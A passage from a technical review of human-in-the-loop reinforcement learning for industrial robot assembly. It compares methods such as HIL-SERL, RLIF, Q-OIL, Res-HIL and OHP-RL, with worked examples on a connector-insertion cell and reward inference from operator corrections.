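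The policies succeeded in 99.8% of 13,096 trials, more than ten times the number of trials in the 2024 study. At that rate, the connector cell would have about two failures per shift. The policies also coped with larger positioning errors than the scripted searches of two robotics firms that the researchers hired for comparison. However, the reward for these tasks came from the known position of the socket. This is more reliable than a classifier, but many cells don't have that information.

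SHaRe-RL is the closest published match to the connector cell. Stranghöner and colleagues inserted industrial connectors with clearances of 0.2 to 0.4 mm. Scripted motions handle the approach, the steps after contact and the return to the start, while the policy controls only the fine insertion, in three directions of movement instead of six. The 3D mouse works in the same three directions, so an operator can demonstrate only motions that the policy can make.

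A separate layer limits the force, whatever the policy or the operator commands. The limit on each axis depends on the contact force *F* that the robot measures:

$$F_{\lim} = F_{\max}\left[\alpha_{\min} + (1-\alpha_{\min})\,e^{-|F|/\theta}\right]$$

(The α and θ here are unrelated to those in the losses.) In free space *F* is 0 and the robot may use the full 30 newtons. On contact the limit shrinks, and θ sets how quickly. The engineer picks θ so that the limit and the measured force are equal at 5 newtons.

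Without the floor, α_min, this design wouldn't settle. If the measured force always follows the limit, the two converge only if a small change in force changes the limit by a smaller amount. With no floor and a meeting point of 5 newtons, an extra newton of force lowers the limit by about 1.8 newtons, and the limit ends up swinging between almost 0 and almost 30 newtons. With a floor of 0.12, an extra newton lowers the limit by about 0.8 newtons, and the swings die out. When Stranghöner and colleagues commanded 20 newtons against a rigid stop, the force settled to within 1 newton of the target after 0.3 seconds on average, though a fragile pin may still take a harder knock at first contact.

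After three hours of training, SHaRe-RL succeeded in 100% of test attempts with a cycle time of 3.5 seconds. A human expert steering the robot also succeeded every time, but took 4.5 seconds. Imitation with the same task structure succeeded in 80% of attempts and took 7.4 seconds, while SHaRe-RL without takeovers succeeded in only 45%. The researchers noticed that people using the mouse usually align one axis after another, while the trained policy improved on this by aligning several at once. The experiment was small, with two training runs per method and 20 test attempts at the end of training.

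### How much the operator has to do, and with what device

Operator time is a large part of the cost of these methods, and two studies from 2026 tried to reduce that time. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, trained a simulated robot to seat window units with 2 mm of clearance on each side. Their policy chooses ten steps, or one second, of motion at a time, because freeing a jammed window takes a sequence such as backing out, pivoting and trying again. They also avoided a policy that averages over its options, because when pivoting left or right would free the window, the average would be to push straight ahead.

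Jin and colleagues store takeover steps only in the buffer for new experience, not with the demonstrations. In the example with 200 attempts, this would cut the takeovers' share of a batch from 27% to 5%, so good and bad takeovers alike would have less effect on training. Their robot also collects 10,000 steps (about 17 minutes) before the first online update, so that the critic has more than demonstrations to learn from at the start.

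The study reports 100% success with 12 to 15 minutes of supervision over three hours of training. Those minutes include only the steps in which the installer was steering, and someone still has to watch for the rest of the three hours to know when to take over. The study also used one operator and reports one training session per method, and nobody has yet shown that the policy works on a real window.

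In PAKT, by Johannsmeier and Narang of NVIDIA, the operator pushes the robot arm by hand instead of using a 3D mouse, and a controller turns the push into motion. A person can easily move an arm faster or more abruptly than the policy is allowed to, so PAKT applies the same limits on speed, acceleration and jerk to the operator's and the policy's actions before storing them. Trimming the actions afterwards would pair each trimmed action in the buffer with the result of the untrimmed one.

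PAKT also has a better motion controller than HIL-SERL, so Johannsmeier and Narang tested a hybrid with the new controller and the old mouse. On memory card insertion the results were:

| | HIL-SERL | New controller, 3D mouse | New controller, hand guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Cycle time | 5.2 s | 4.07 s | 4.0 s |
| Time for 20 demonstrations | 243 s | 219 s | 182 s |
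| Cumulative intervention score | 8,780 | 5,205 | 3,325 |

The new controller accounts for nearly all of the gain in success and speed, while hand guidance mainly reduces the operator's work. Across the four tasks, hand guidance lowered the intervention score (the intervention rate summed over training) by 34% to 64% compared with the mouse on the same controller. A single trained operator, who knew which device was being tested, made all the interventions, and only memory card insertion had more than one training run. Johannsmeier and Narang cite a study with 20 participants in which a gamepad produced shorter paths and lower forces than hand guidance, though programming took longer.

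PAKT's force estimate can't separate the operator's push from the contact between the parts, so its policy doesn't use force. The connector cell's state does include the forces at the wrist, so hand-guided takeovers could fill the buffer with forces that never occur when the policy controls the arm, depending on where the sensor sits and where the operator holds the arm. I'd keep the mouse for that cell unless someone has ruled this out.

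### Larger models and company claims

All of these systems train a small policy for one task. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, instead applies corrections to a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) calls the training method RECAP. A value function, which plays a similar role to the critic, estimates how well the task is going. Training uses these estimates to label each action by whether it turned out sufficiently better than expected, and the model learns to produce actions with the label as an extra input. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts RECAP to humanoid robots in shops, explains that the label stays fixed at "true" during deployment to steer the robot towards the better actions it has seen, and that the value function is no longer needed.

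RECAP thus sits between HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL. The model still learns by imitation, but it distinguishes good examples from bad ones. Physical Intelligence has tried it on assembling boxes for a factory. The result is encouraging, but the task allows looser tolerances than fitting a connector with 0.2 mm of clearance. Stranghöner and colleagues consider it an open question whether such methods carry over to specialised assembly, where the tasks differ from the pretraining data and a plant has few examples of its own.

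The Chinese robot maker AGIBOT has gone furthest in deploying production-line robots trained partly with reinforcement learning, at least by its own account. AGIBOT (2026) announced in April that its G2 robots were loading and unloading tablets at test stations in a Longcheer factory in Nanchang. In the release, the company credits simulation-based validation, reinforcement learning and on-device intelligence, but it doesn't say where the reward comes from or whether operators' corrections play any part in training.

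In June the company livestreamed the robots at work. OKDIARIO's *China pone robots a trabajar durante 6 días consecutivos* relays AGIBOT's figures of 64,828 tasks in more than 64 hours with a success rate of 99.99%, which would mean about six failures. A release from AGIBOT (2026) puts the livestream at about 100 cumulative hours. The OKDIARIO figures work out to roughly 1,000 tasks an hour, but the company had earlier claimed a peak of 310 tablets an hour, so either one tablet counts as several tasks or the total pools several robots or lines. The figures come from the vendor and, unlike the trials of HIL-SERL or SHaRe-RL, include no comparison with another method on the same task. There seems to be demand, since Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026) reports plans for dozens more G2 robots at smartphone test stations with another manufacturer, Lens Technology.

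## Using the intervention itself as a reward or a penalty

HIL-SERL and similar methods need a success detector. Some cells have no reliable one, and some operators can tell that an insertion is going wrong but can't steer it well. For such cases, *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) proposes training on the timing of interventions alone. Its example is a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake late. Training it to avoid such interventions instead teaches it to stay out of the situation.

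### A penalty for being stopped

RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) assigns a reward of −1 to the step just before an operator intervenes and 0 to every other step, so even seating the connector in attempt 412 earns no reward. An ordinary off-policy algorithm then trains on all the steps, including those in which the operator steers. The critic's estimate for an action is therefore the negative of the expected number of future interventions, with later ones discounted.

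This only works if operators step in for a reason. Luo, Dong and colleagues describe the operator with two policies. One, π_exp, is how the operator steers. The other, π_ref, is the operator's standard for good work, which can be much higher. The operator intervenes with probability β if

$$Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi_{\text{exp}}(s)) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi(s)) + \delta$$

and with probability 1 − β otherwise. In words, the operator steps in when the policy's action is worse than the operator's own by more than δ, judged by the reference standard. The simulations used a β of about 0.95. Taken literally, this operator would interrupt a faultless policy at one step in 20, or every two seconds in the connector cell, so the model is rough.

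### What the bound guarantees

Let *V* be the expected return from the start of an attempt, measured with the true task reward, which training never sees. *V*\* belongs to the best possible policy and *V*^π̃ to a policy that maximises RLIF's reward. Then Luo, Dong and colleagues prove that

$$V^{*}-V^{\tilde\pi} \le \min\{V^{*}-V^{\text{ref}},\; V^{*}-V^{\text{exp}}\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

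The first term is the gap between the best policy and the better of the operator's two policies. The second term accounts for losses from actions the operator doesn't correct. A policy that gives no cause for intervention never picks an action more than δ worse than the operator's standard, and it can lose value only where its action differs from that standard, which happens in a share ε of visited states. Summing these losses over all future steps, with discounting, gives δε/(1 − γ).

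With δ at 0.1, ε at 0.2 and γ at 0.97, the second term is 0.02/0.03, or 0.67. The proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1 at every step, so no return can exceed 1/0.03, or about 33, and 0.67 is 2% of that. Suppose the operator's steering falls 6 short of the best return and the operator's standard falls 2 short. RLIF's policy is then at most 2 + 0.67, or 2.67, short. The corresponding bound for DAgger uses only the steering's shortfall, so it is 6 + 0.67, or 6.67. Both figures are upper limits, so they don't prove that RLIF does better in any particular cell.

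The 2% also doesn't carry over to the connector cell. If the true reward is a single 1 for a seated connector, no return can exceed 1, so a possible loss of 0.67 is most of the maximum return. For the loss to be 2%, the operator would have to react to differences in value of 0.003, which is unrealistic. The cell's motions are also continuous, so the policy's action almost never matches the operator's exactly, and ε is close to 1 rather than 0.2. The bound explains why RLIF can outperform a clumsy operator, but an engineer can't use it to predict scrap.

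### The 2023 experiments

Luo, Dong and colleagues tested RLIF in simulation on a hand that turns a pen and on two figures that walk or hop. Simulated experts of varying skill supplied the corrections, and a separate value function determined when they intervened. Scores for the pen task are success rates; for the other tasks, 100 is the score of a reference expert.

| Task | Expert's own level | RLIF | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
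|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | about 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | about 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking | about 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | about 110% | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopping | about 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 |

An expert who could barely walk was enough to train a policy that walked well, as long as the interventions were well timed. When they came at random, the score with that expert fell from 103 to 19. Random timing did little harm with the strong walking expert, probably because the expert's steps still received a reward of 0 while the policy's steps were penalized. This pulls the policy towards the expert's actions whatever the timing, which helps if the expert is good.

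However, the weak walking expert's score of 103 relied on a value function trained on the best data to judge when to intervene. With a value function trained on a 10% expert's data, the score fell to 34. RLIF therefore needs good judgement from the operator rather than good steering. Luo, Dong and colleagues report that RLIF performs two to three times as well as the best DAgger variants on average, but their own task averages give 1.4 to 2.1 times.

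They also ran RLIF on a real arm, at the connector cell's rate of 10 decisions a second. A person supervised with a 3D mouse, and every touch of the mouse counted as an intervention. Starting from five mediocre demonstrations, the arm learned to fit a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in 20 minutes, including resets. It succeeded in all 20 test trials, though that is still compatible with a true success rate of about 86%. The arm also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success. The cloth task is the better argument for RLIF, because it's hard to program a test for whether a cloth is unfolded.

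### Learning from the steps nobody corrected

RLIF assigns a reward of 0 to a step without an intervention and leaves the critic to estimate the step's value. Expert Intervention Learning instead treats the operator's inaction as information about that step. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a driver who supervises a car and intervenes only when its driving isn't good enough. If the driver doesn't intervene, the car's action was acceptable, even if the driver would have done something else.

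The method learns a cost *C*(*s*,*a*), and the policy picks the action with the lowest cost. This cost isn't a critic, because it doesn't estimate future rewards. It only has to satisfy constraints relative to a threshold *B*:

- For steps that the operator left alone, *C*(*s*,*a*) ≤ *B*.
- For the last steps before a takeover, *C*(*s*,*a*) > *B*.
- For takeover steps, the operator's action must cost less than every other action in that state.

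A step that breaks a constraint adds a loss equal to the size of the violation. For example, an acceptable step with a cost of *B* + 0.3 adds a loss of 0.3. Training reduces the sum of these losses, with the losses from takeover steps multiplied by a weight.

The engineer has to choose how many steps before the takeover count as bad. The longer journal version, *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), uses 15, because the car planned 15 steps ahead and the driver's reaction time was shorter than that. In attempt 412, the same window would mark steps 46 to 60 as bad, which happens to be where the sideways force climbed. Another cell needs its own window, chosen from its logs. If the window is too short, the constraints label the faulty motion as acceptable.

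On a one-tenth-scale model car, Spencer and colleagues' method learned to take a sharp corner without collisions from 1,120 steps of driving, 311 of them by the expert. HG-DAgger needed only 560 steps, 223 of them by the expert, but its steering was about 60% jerkier, and the car weaved because it had learned only from the driver's abrupt recoveries. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues also found that an expert who intervened too early kept the car out of the states it needed to learn about, while one who intervened too late gave it too few corrections.

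The threshold constraints don't need the operator's actions, so a log of emergency stops is enough in principle to learn which states and actions to avoid. This makes the method useful for equipment that nobody can control by hand. But it treats every failure the operator misses as acceptable work, so a plant should use uncorrected steps only from periods when somebody was watching. Operators who judge similar situations differently, or step in at different times, also produce contradictory labels, which limited how well the policy could drive in a simulated racing task.

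### When standing still scores best

A penalty for interventions does not reward the policy for seating a connector. Suppose one policy inserts connectors and draws a takeover in 5% of attempts. With a penalty of −1 per takeover and no discounting, it averages −0.05 per attempt. Another policy holds the connector still above the housing. If the operator does not intervene, it scores 0, so training on the penalty alone favours the second policy.

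Adding a reward for success makes inserting the connector score higher than standing still. If each seated connector earns 10 and the inserting policy succeeds in 90% of attempts, it averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.05, or 8.95, while standing still remains at 0. In principle, any reward above 0.06 would be enough, but a larger one allows for discounting over a long attempt and for errors in the critic.

The arm in the RLIF experiment had no such reward and still learned to insert pegs, presumably because its supervisor stepped in when it stalled. In the example, standing still becomes the worse choice once the operator interrupts more than 5% of stalled attempts. A researcher standing next to one robot will interrupt that often, but an operator with four cells may not mind if one is idle. Operators will mostly code takeovers of a stalled robot as "speed", so an engineer who drops those takeovers from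 training removes the only penalties that keep the policy moving.

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* assigns a reward of 10 for success and −0.05 for every other step, so the reward does not depend on the operator's patience. An attempt that stalls for 100 steps receives a total of −5, while one that succeeds at step 80 receives about 6.

### When the penalty arrives late

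Suppose the policy tilts the connector at step 50 and the operator needs a second to notice and take over. The takeover starts at step 61, and the −1 is applied to step 60, ten steps after the mistake.

If the sensors show the tilt, the critic can still trace the penalty to its cause, because the states from step 51 onwards differ from those in a good attempt and end in a takeover. With gamma lowered to 0.97, step 60 has a value of −1, step 59 has −0.97, and the tilt at step 50 has −0.97¹⁰, or −0.74. Keeping the connector level at step 50 leads to no takeover and is worth 0, so the policy learns to keep it level. The harmless motions at steps 51 to 60 also get low values, but so does every alternative to them, because the takeover follows whichever action is chosen. The policy compares actions within the same state, so those low values don't change its behaviour there.

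Hidden state breaks this chain. Suppose that in one attempt in ten, a certain motion at step 50 makes the connector slip in the gripper where no camera can see it. When the robot pushes down at step 60, the operator hears the problem and takes over. The states at steps 51 to 60 look the same with or without the slip, so the critic averages the two cases and gives pushing down a value of −0.1. About −0.074 reaches step 50, and it applies equally to the motion that caused the slip and the motion that didn't, so training does nothing to discourage the actual mistake. It discourages pushing down instead, because an attempt that waits above the housing makes no sound, draws no takeover and has a value of 0.

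The best remedy is to add the missing information to the state, for example with a microphone or a short history of wrist forces. The engineer can also move the penalty back by the measured lag, although the lag varies between operators. A third option is to train the critic on the sum of the actual rewards over the next dozen steps and its own estimate of the rewards after that. The −0.74 penalty is then credited directly to the slip instead of being passed back through states that look alike.

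That horizon shouldn't be much longer than the lag requires. When *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, used a horizon of 50 steps instead of 16, success at erasing a whiteboard fell from 80% to 65%. The placement of the penalty also mattered. Operators first adjust to the robot's position when they take over, and ROVE places its penalty after this adjustment by default. In the same experiment, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover lowered success to 50%, because the adjustment then counted as part of the recovery. Placing the penalty slightly late only loses a few good steps. These figures come from a single task, and an operator with a 3D mouse probably needs less adjustment than one controlling a humanoid.

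### How people actually step in

In RLIF's model, the operator judges one action at a time. The eight people in the simulator study by Teegavarapu and colleagues tended instead to step in when progress had stalled. The researchers tested how well each account predicted interventions in held-out data. A rule like RLIF's predicted 45% of the real interventions, and 11% of its predictions were correct. A rule based on recent progress did clearly better, predicting 61% of them, but still only 17.5% of its predictions were correct. Random guesses made at the same overall rate as real interventions were correct about 8% of the time.

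The study may also overstate how naturally people react to stalls. The researchers introduced participants to an intervention protocol beforehand, and participants stepped in when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. If the protocol gave stalling as a reason to intervene, the result partly reflects the instructions.

If a supervisor intervenes in response to stalls, penalising the intervention does discourage standing still. But a stall may start long before anyone reacts, so a −1 on the last step depends even more on the critic and the sensors to link it to the start of the stall.

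The corrections were useful hints on average but poor examples to copy. Teegavarapu and colleagues divided the number of steps to the goal after an action by the number after the best action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for demonstrations. If the best motion would leave a connector 10 steps from its seat, a correction with the average ratio would leave it about 32 steps away. About 30% of takeovers ended further from the goal than they began. Still, the person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

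People also often used a different strategy from the one the policy eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. Both strategies could work, since the people and the final policies each succeeded roughly 70% to 80% of the time. In the connector cell, an operator might hook in the latch side first while the policy is learning to push straight down, and a policy that mixes the two may fail.

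### A bonus for the operator's steps

Q-OIL, the method that Teegavarapu and colleagues built on these findings, gives a bonus to the takeover steps, 61 to 80, so that the policy tries what the operator did. RLIF's penalty applies to a different step, step 60, so that the policy avoids what led to the takeover. Q-OIL also keeps the reward for task success, which lets the policy move away from a clumsy correction later.

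Adding the bonus to an ordinary critic would teach the policy to jam connectors. For example, the bonus might be 0.1 per step, the reward for seating the connector 1, and gamma 0.97. Once the policy favours the operator's motions, the critic's value for the jammed state includes the 20 bonuses. Discounted to step 60, the bonuses add up to 1.47 and the seated connector adds 0.54, so the push that caused the jam is worth about 2.02. A clean motion at step 60 that seats the connector ten steps later is worth only 0.74.

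Q-OIL avoids this with two critics. The task critic, *Q*_task, learns from task success alone. The optimistic critic, *Q*_opt, adds the bonus *b* for the current step but takes the value of everything afterwards from the task critic:

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{takeover}] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

The operator's action at step 61 is then worth 0.1 + 0.56, or 0.66, which encourages the policy to try it. The push at step 60 is worth 0.54, because the task critic is trained without bonuses. The clean motion is still worth 0.74, so the policy prefers it. Training moves the policy towards actions that the optimistic critic rates highly and, more weakly, towards the operator's recorded actions.

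In simulation, Q-OIL with two critics worked about equally well for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-critic version got worse as the bonus grew. The bonus's effect also fades as takeovers become rare. If the operator steers 10% of the time for 200 attempts and then not at all for 800, takeover steps make up 2% of the buffer. This fading depends on sampling training batches uniformly from the buffer. HIL-SERL stores takeovers twice, which would keep the effect much stronger. Even with uniform sampling, the bonus on a particular corrected motion fades only once the policy makes the same motion unaided.

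Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL did best. RLIF and HIL-SERL's approach both failed to learn within the limits of 8,000 steps for one task and 12,000 for the other, or 13 and 20 minutes at the connector cell's rate. HIL-SERL's original tasks mostly took one to two and a half hours, so the comparison shows that Q-OIL learns faster but doesn't rule out the other methods learning these tasks with more training. On a real arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the other methods, with nearly 30% less operator effort, though only one person supervised those runs. With simulated experts who never failed, Q-OIL's advantage shrank and imitation became competitive, so a plant with very skilled operators has less to gain from it.

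### A small penalty alongside the task reward

Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, use intervention timing more cautiously. Their system, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, keeps a policy trained by imitation fixed and learns only a correction that it adds to each of that policy's actions. Success earns 10 and failure costs 2. If *t* is the last step before a takeover, the reward also changes to

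$$\tilde r_{t-i} = r_{t-i} - \lambda\rho^{i}, \qquad i = 0, 1, 2$$

with λ at 0.05 and ρ at 0.6. In attempt 412, step 60 would lose 0.05, step 59 would lose 0.03 and step 58 would lose 0.018. The fading size reflects growing doubt about whether earlier steps contributed. Only the first two takeovers in an attempt count, so the penalties never exceed 0.2, or 2% of the reward for success. A policy that stands still to avoid them would lose far more than it saves. The three steps cover less than half a second at the robot's 7 decisions a second, however, so with a one-second lag the critic still has to trace the penalty back.

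The system reached 100% success at an easy peg insertion in 8 minutes. Without the intervention penalty, it reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed regular help. The effect is surprisingly large for such a small penalty, since finishing one step later near the goal already lowers the return by about 0.3 through discounting. It is unclear from the description whether this test also removed the −2 for failed attempts, which would explain part of the difference. Training the correction to match the operator's recorded actions mattered more, as success was 20% without it.

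On a harder peg insertion, Res-HIL succeeded 96% of the time and HIL-SERL 94%, but HIL-SERL's successful insertions were faster. On a longer task, routing a cable around an obstacle and plugging it in, Res-HIL reached 88% with two cameras and 100% with three, while HIL-SERL never succeeded in 45 minutes. Res-HIL started from an imitation policy that could already do the cable task about half of the time or more, so these results don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

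*UniIntervene* (2026) also combines the task reward with a penalty for interventions, but it trains a module to decide when to intervene and what to do instead. The module steps in after a sustained lack of progress. This would make the timing of interventions more consistent than when different operators decide, but the module can't react to a scrape that only a person hears.

### Which one suits which plant

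A penalty alone suits a task with no automatic measure of success, provided that a person watches every attempt and interrupts the robot if it stalls. An engineer can arrange this for a few days while setting up a cell, but keeping it up across three shifts is much harder. Expert Intervention Learning suits equipment that has an emergency stop but no way to steer it, and goals that amount to staying within acceptable limits. In a slow process, its window before the intervention must be at least as long as the plant's delay, which was nearly two minutes in the air-separation exercise.

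When success can be detected but is rare, Q-OIL's bonus makes better use of operators who know roughly what to do but steer imprecisely. If the plant already has a policy that works about half the time, learning a correction to it, as Iavorskaia and colleagues do, is likely to be quicker than training a new one.

The connector cell can detect when a connector is seated, so successful seating should remain the main reward. A small, capped penalty for the period before each takeover is worth adding, with the length of that period based on the cell's measured reaction lag. The penalty should apply only when the reason code attributes the takeover to the policy. The engineer should judge the new policy by part inspection results, because training on this penalty lowers the takeover rate whether or not the connectors get better.

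## Inferring what the operator wanted

An intervention penalty records when an operator objected, but not what they objected to. Reward inference is used to infer the objection, assuming the operator has a reward in mind that differs somewhat from the one the policy is following. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) proposed this for people who push a robot arm while it works. The arm revises its reward after a push, so the push also changes what it does later, in places where nobody touched it, whereas an ordinary arm yields and then returns to its planned path.

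### From one changed push to new weights

The simplest reward of this kind is a weighted sum,

$$R = \theta\cdot\phi,$$

where φ lists measurable features of a motion and θ holds the weight of each. For the connector cell's final push, take two features, the force in newtons and the duration in seconds, with starting weights of −0.1 and −1. The policy pushes with 12 N for 3 s. The operator changes this to 8 N for 4 s. The policy's push scores −1.2 − 3, or −4.2, and the operator's scores −0.8 − 4, or −4.8, so the current reward ranks the operator's version lower.

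Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, derive a correction to the weights from two assumptions. The operator's motion should score higher than the original under the true weights, and the true weights are probably not far from the current ones. The new weights θ′ therefore maximise

$$\theta'\cdot(\phi_{\text{corrected}}-\phi_{\text{original}}) - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2.$$

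Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,(\phi_{\text{corrected}}-\phi_{\text{original}}).$$

The operator lowered the force by 4 N and raised the duration by 1 second. With α at 0.05, the weights move by −0.2 and +0.05, to (−0.3, −0.95). The policy's push now scores −6.45 and the operator's −6.2, so the ranking has flipped. Under the starting weights, a second was worth 10 N, but the operator accepted an extra second to save only 4 N. Under the new weights, a second is worth about 3.2 N.

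Losey and colleagues tested this with ten people and a robot arm that carried a cup incorrectly, for instance too high above the table. People pushed less hard and for less time when the arm updated its weights than when it only yielded. They also rated the updating arm's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the yielding arm. Each task had only one unknown weight, which makes the inference about as easy as it can be.

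The method works well for an override, because the log holds both the old and the new setting. A takeover is harder, because the motion that the policy would have made from step 61 onwards never happened. The engineer has to predict that motion's features from a simulator or from similar attempts.

### Updating one feature at a time

The update also raised the weight on time from −1 to −0.95, which reduces the penalty for slowness. The operator may not have intended this, and may only have accepted the extra second to get a gentler push.

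One correction does little damage. But if the log holds 20 identical corrections, all made while the same policy version was running, and the engineer applies them together, the weight on time reaches exactly 0 and the policy is no longer rewarded for speed. With one more correction, it would be rewarded for being slow.

Losey and colleagues address this by updating only the weight of the feature that the person changed most. If that feature is force, the weights become (−0.3, −1) and the two pushes score −6.6 and −6.4. The ranking still flips, and the weight on time doesn't change.

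To decide which feature changed most, the method first normalises the features to a common scale. The ranges used for this can determine which weight is updated. Suppose the operator's correction changes force by 4 N and duration by 1 s. If force can range from 0 to 20 N and duration from 0 to 10 s, these changes are 20% and 10% of the ranges, so the method updates the weight on force. But if the engineer narrows the duration range to 2 to 5 s because real pushes last that long, 1 s is a third of the range. The same correction then changes only the weight on duration, and the policy learns that slow pushes carry little penalty but learns nothing about force.

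In simulation, changing only one weight instead of all of them helped when the teacher was clumsy. A simulated person who tended to pull the arm towards their own body while correcting its height had to intervene for an average of 5.24 time steps when every weight changed, and 3.56 when only one did. With a perfect teacher, the two versions behaved identically.

Results from twelve real people were more mixed. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, updating one feature at a time produced a more accurate reward. When only the height was wrong, this method preserved the angle better but learned the height less accurately, presumably because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, but it didn't significantly reduce the time or force people put into corrections. In a plant, the method makes most sense where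 operators usually fix one thing at a time but the controls make them disturb others.

### How strongly a comparison counts

Flipping the ranking doesn't say how firmly the reward now favours the operator's push. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options, turns the scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}.$$

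Before the update, the operator's push scored 0.6 less than the policy's, which gave it a 35% chance of being preferred. After the update, it scored 0.25 more, which raised the chance to 56%. The new reward therefore ranks the operator's push only slightly above the policy's, and it would take a few more corrections to make the preference clear.

An engineer can also use this model to fit the weights, choosing those that make the recorded preferences most probable. Each training step then moves the weights in the same direction as before, but by α(1 − *P*) times the change in features, so the steps shrink as the reward comes to agree with the operator. After twenty passes over the same correction, the weight on time would be about −0.80 instead of 0.

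The model also works for comparisons without a correction, such as asking an operator which of two recorded insertions was better. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey train a single reward model on all three kinds of input. They assume nothing about the task beforehand, so nobody has to list features first.

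### Takeovers as preferences

A takeover contains a comparison at every step, between what the policy proposed and what the operator did. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, use these pairs without fitting a reward to them. Their system stores the executed action as preferred and the policy's proposal as rejected. The critic learns from task success and from executed actions alone, much as in HIL-SERL. The policy gets an additional loss that pulls its action *a* towards the preferred one and away from the rejected one:

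$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert a-a_{\text{preferred}}\rVert-\lVert a-a_{\text{rejected}}\rVert\big).$$

The gate β(*s*) is a learned number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the operator's preference counts in a given state. Training pushes it towards 0 in states where nobody intervened. In corrected states, its target is the Bradley–Terry probability computed from the critic's values for the operator's action and the policy's current one. If the operator's first action in attempt 412 is worth 0.83 and the policy's action, to keep pushing, is worth 0, the target is 0.70. Once the policy's action is as good as the operator's, the target falls to 0.50, so the operator's influence weakens as the policy improves. That influence never quite disappears, because a single reward of 1 for success keeps the values roughly between 0 and 1, and the target therefore can't fall much below 0.27.

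In one of the three test tasks, the arm had to press a bell from above, because a sideways touch could tip it over. The operator stepped in when the gripper drifted into a bad position. Policies trained without the preference term tended to rush into contact and move sideways near the bell. A successful press earned the same reward with or without that sideways motion. The connector cell has a similar problem, because a click with a scrape earns as much reward as a clean one.

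| Success without help | OHP-RL | SILRI | HIL-SERL | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the bell | 100% | 100% | 98% | 64% |
| Pushing a ball | 70% | 46% | 36% | 26% |
| Moving a sandbag | 68% | 66% | 16% | 12% |

SILRI, which pulls the policy towards imitating the operator, does about as well on two of the three tasks and clearly worse only on the ball. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 trials each, so the gap on the sandbag may be a single trial.

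In a second sandbag experiment, the operator only moved the arm away from trouble, without bringing it closer to the goal. SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. This result is more useful to an engineer than the first because many operators will correct a cell the same way, by backing the connector out and letting go. Treating such a correction as preferable to what the robot was doing works better than copying it.

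However, preferences could not replace the task reward. When Mo and colleagues removed the reinforcement-learning part of the policy's training, success on the bell fell to 34%. With the gate fixed at 0.5 everywhere, success was 76%. The method also produces no readable weights, so nobody can check what the policy has learned about force or speed.

### Preferences in a simulated penicillin reactor

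In process control, a correction can take hours to show its effect, and asking an expert to compare recorded stretches of operation is often easier than waiting for a correction. *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback* (Gerold, Brandner and Lucia, 2026) takes this approach with a simulated batch reactor in which microorganisms make penicillin. The controller should set the feed so that the reactor produces as much penicillin as possible in a fixed time while the biomass stays below 3.7 mol per litre, since more would run short of oxygen.

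Gerold and colleagues started from a deliberately mediocre neural network that imitates a model-based controller. They cut 350 ten-minute clips from recorded runs and collected 2,133 comparisons between pairs. Some judgements followed simple patterns, such as always rejecting a clip that broke the biomass limit when the other didn't, so they turned these into automatic rules. The expert judged the remaining pairs, mainly deciding whether more penicillin now was better than more biomass, which speeds up penicillin production later. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the comparisons and used it to train the network further.

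The researchers compared this learned reward with one that engineers wrote by hand and with a hybrid that adds a learned term to the handwritten formula. They trained 25 policies with each reward and reported the best three. The starting network had an average return of 96.4. The best hybrid policy reached 110.1, compared with 108.9 for the handwritten reward and 106.8 for the learned one. Averaged over the three reported policies, however, the hybrid came last at 105.1, behind the handwritten reward at 106.3 and the learned reward at 105.6. All three rewards improved the controller, but the study doesn't show which is best.

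Clip length had a clearer effect. In the table, each policy ran for 15,000 steps, and the return excludes any penalty for breaking the limit.

| Trained on | Returns of the best three policies | Steps over the biomass limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5-minute clips | 101.7, 99.2, 94.1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 10-minute clips | 106.8, 106.5, 103.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 20-minute clips | 111.5, 109.2, 101.4 | 283, 171, 0 |
| A mix of all lengths | 108.4, 108.3, 108.2 | 0, 0, 0 |
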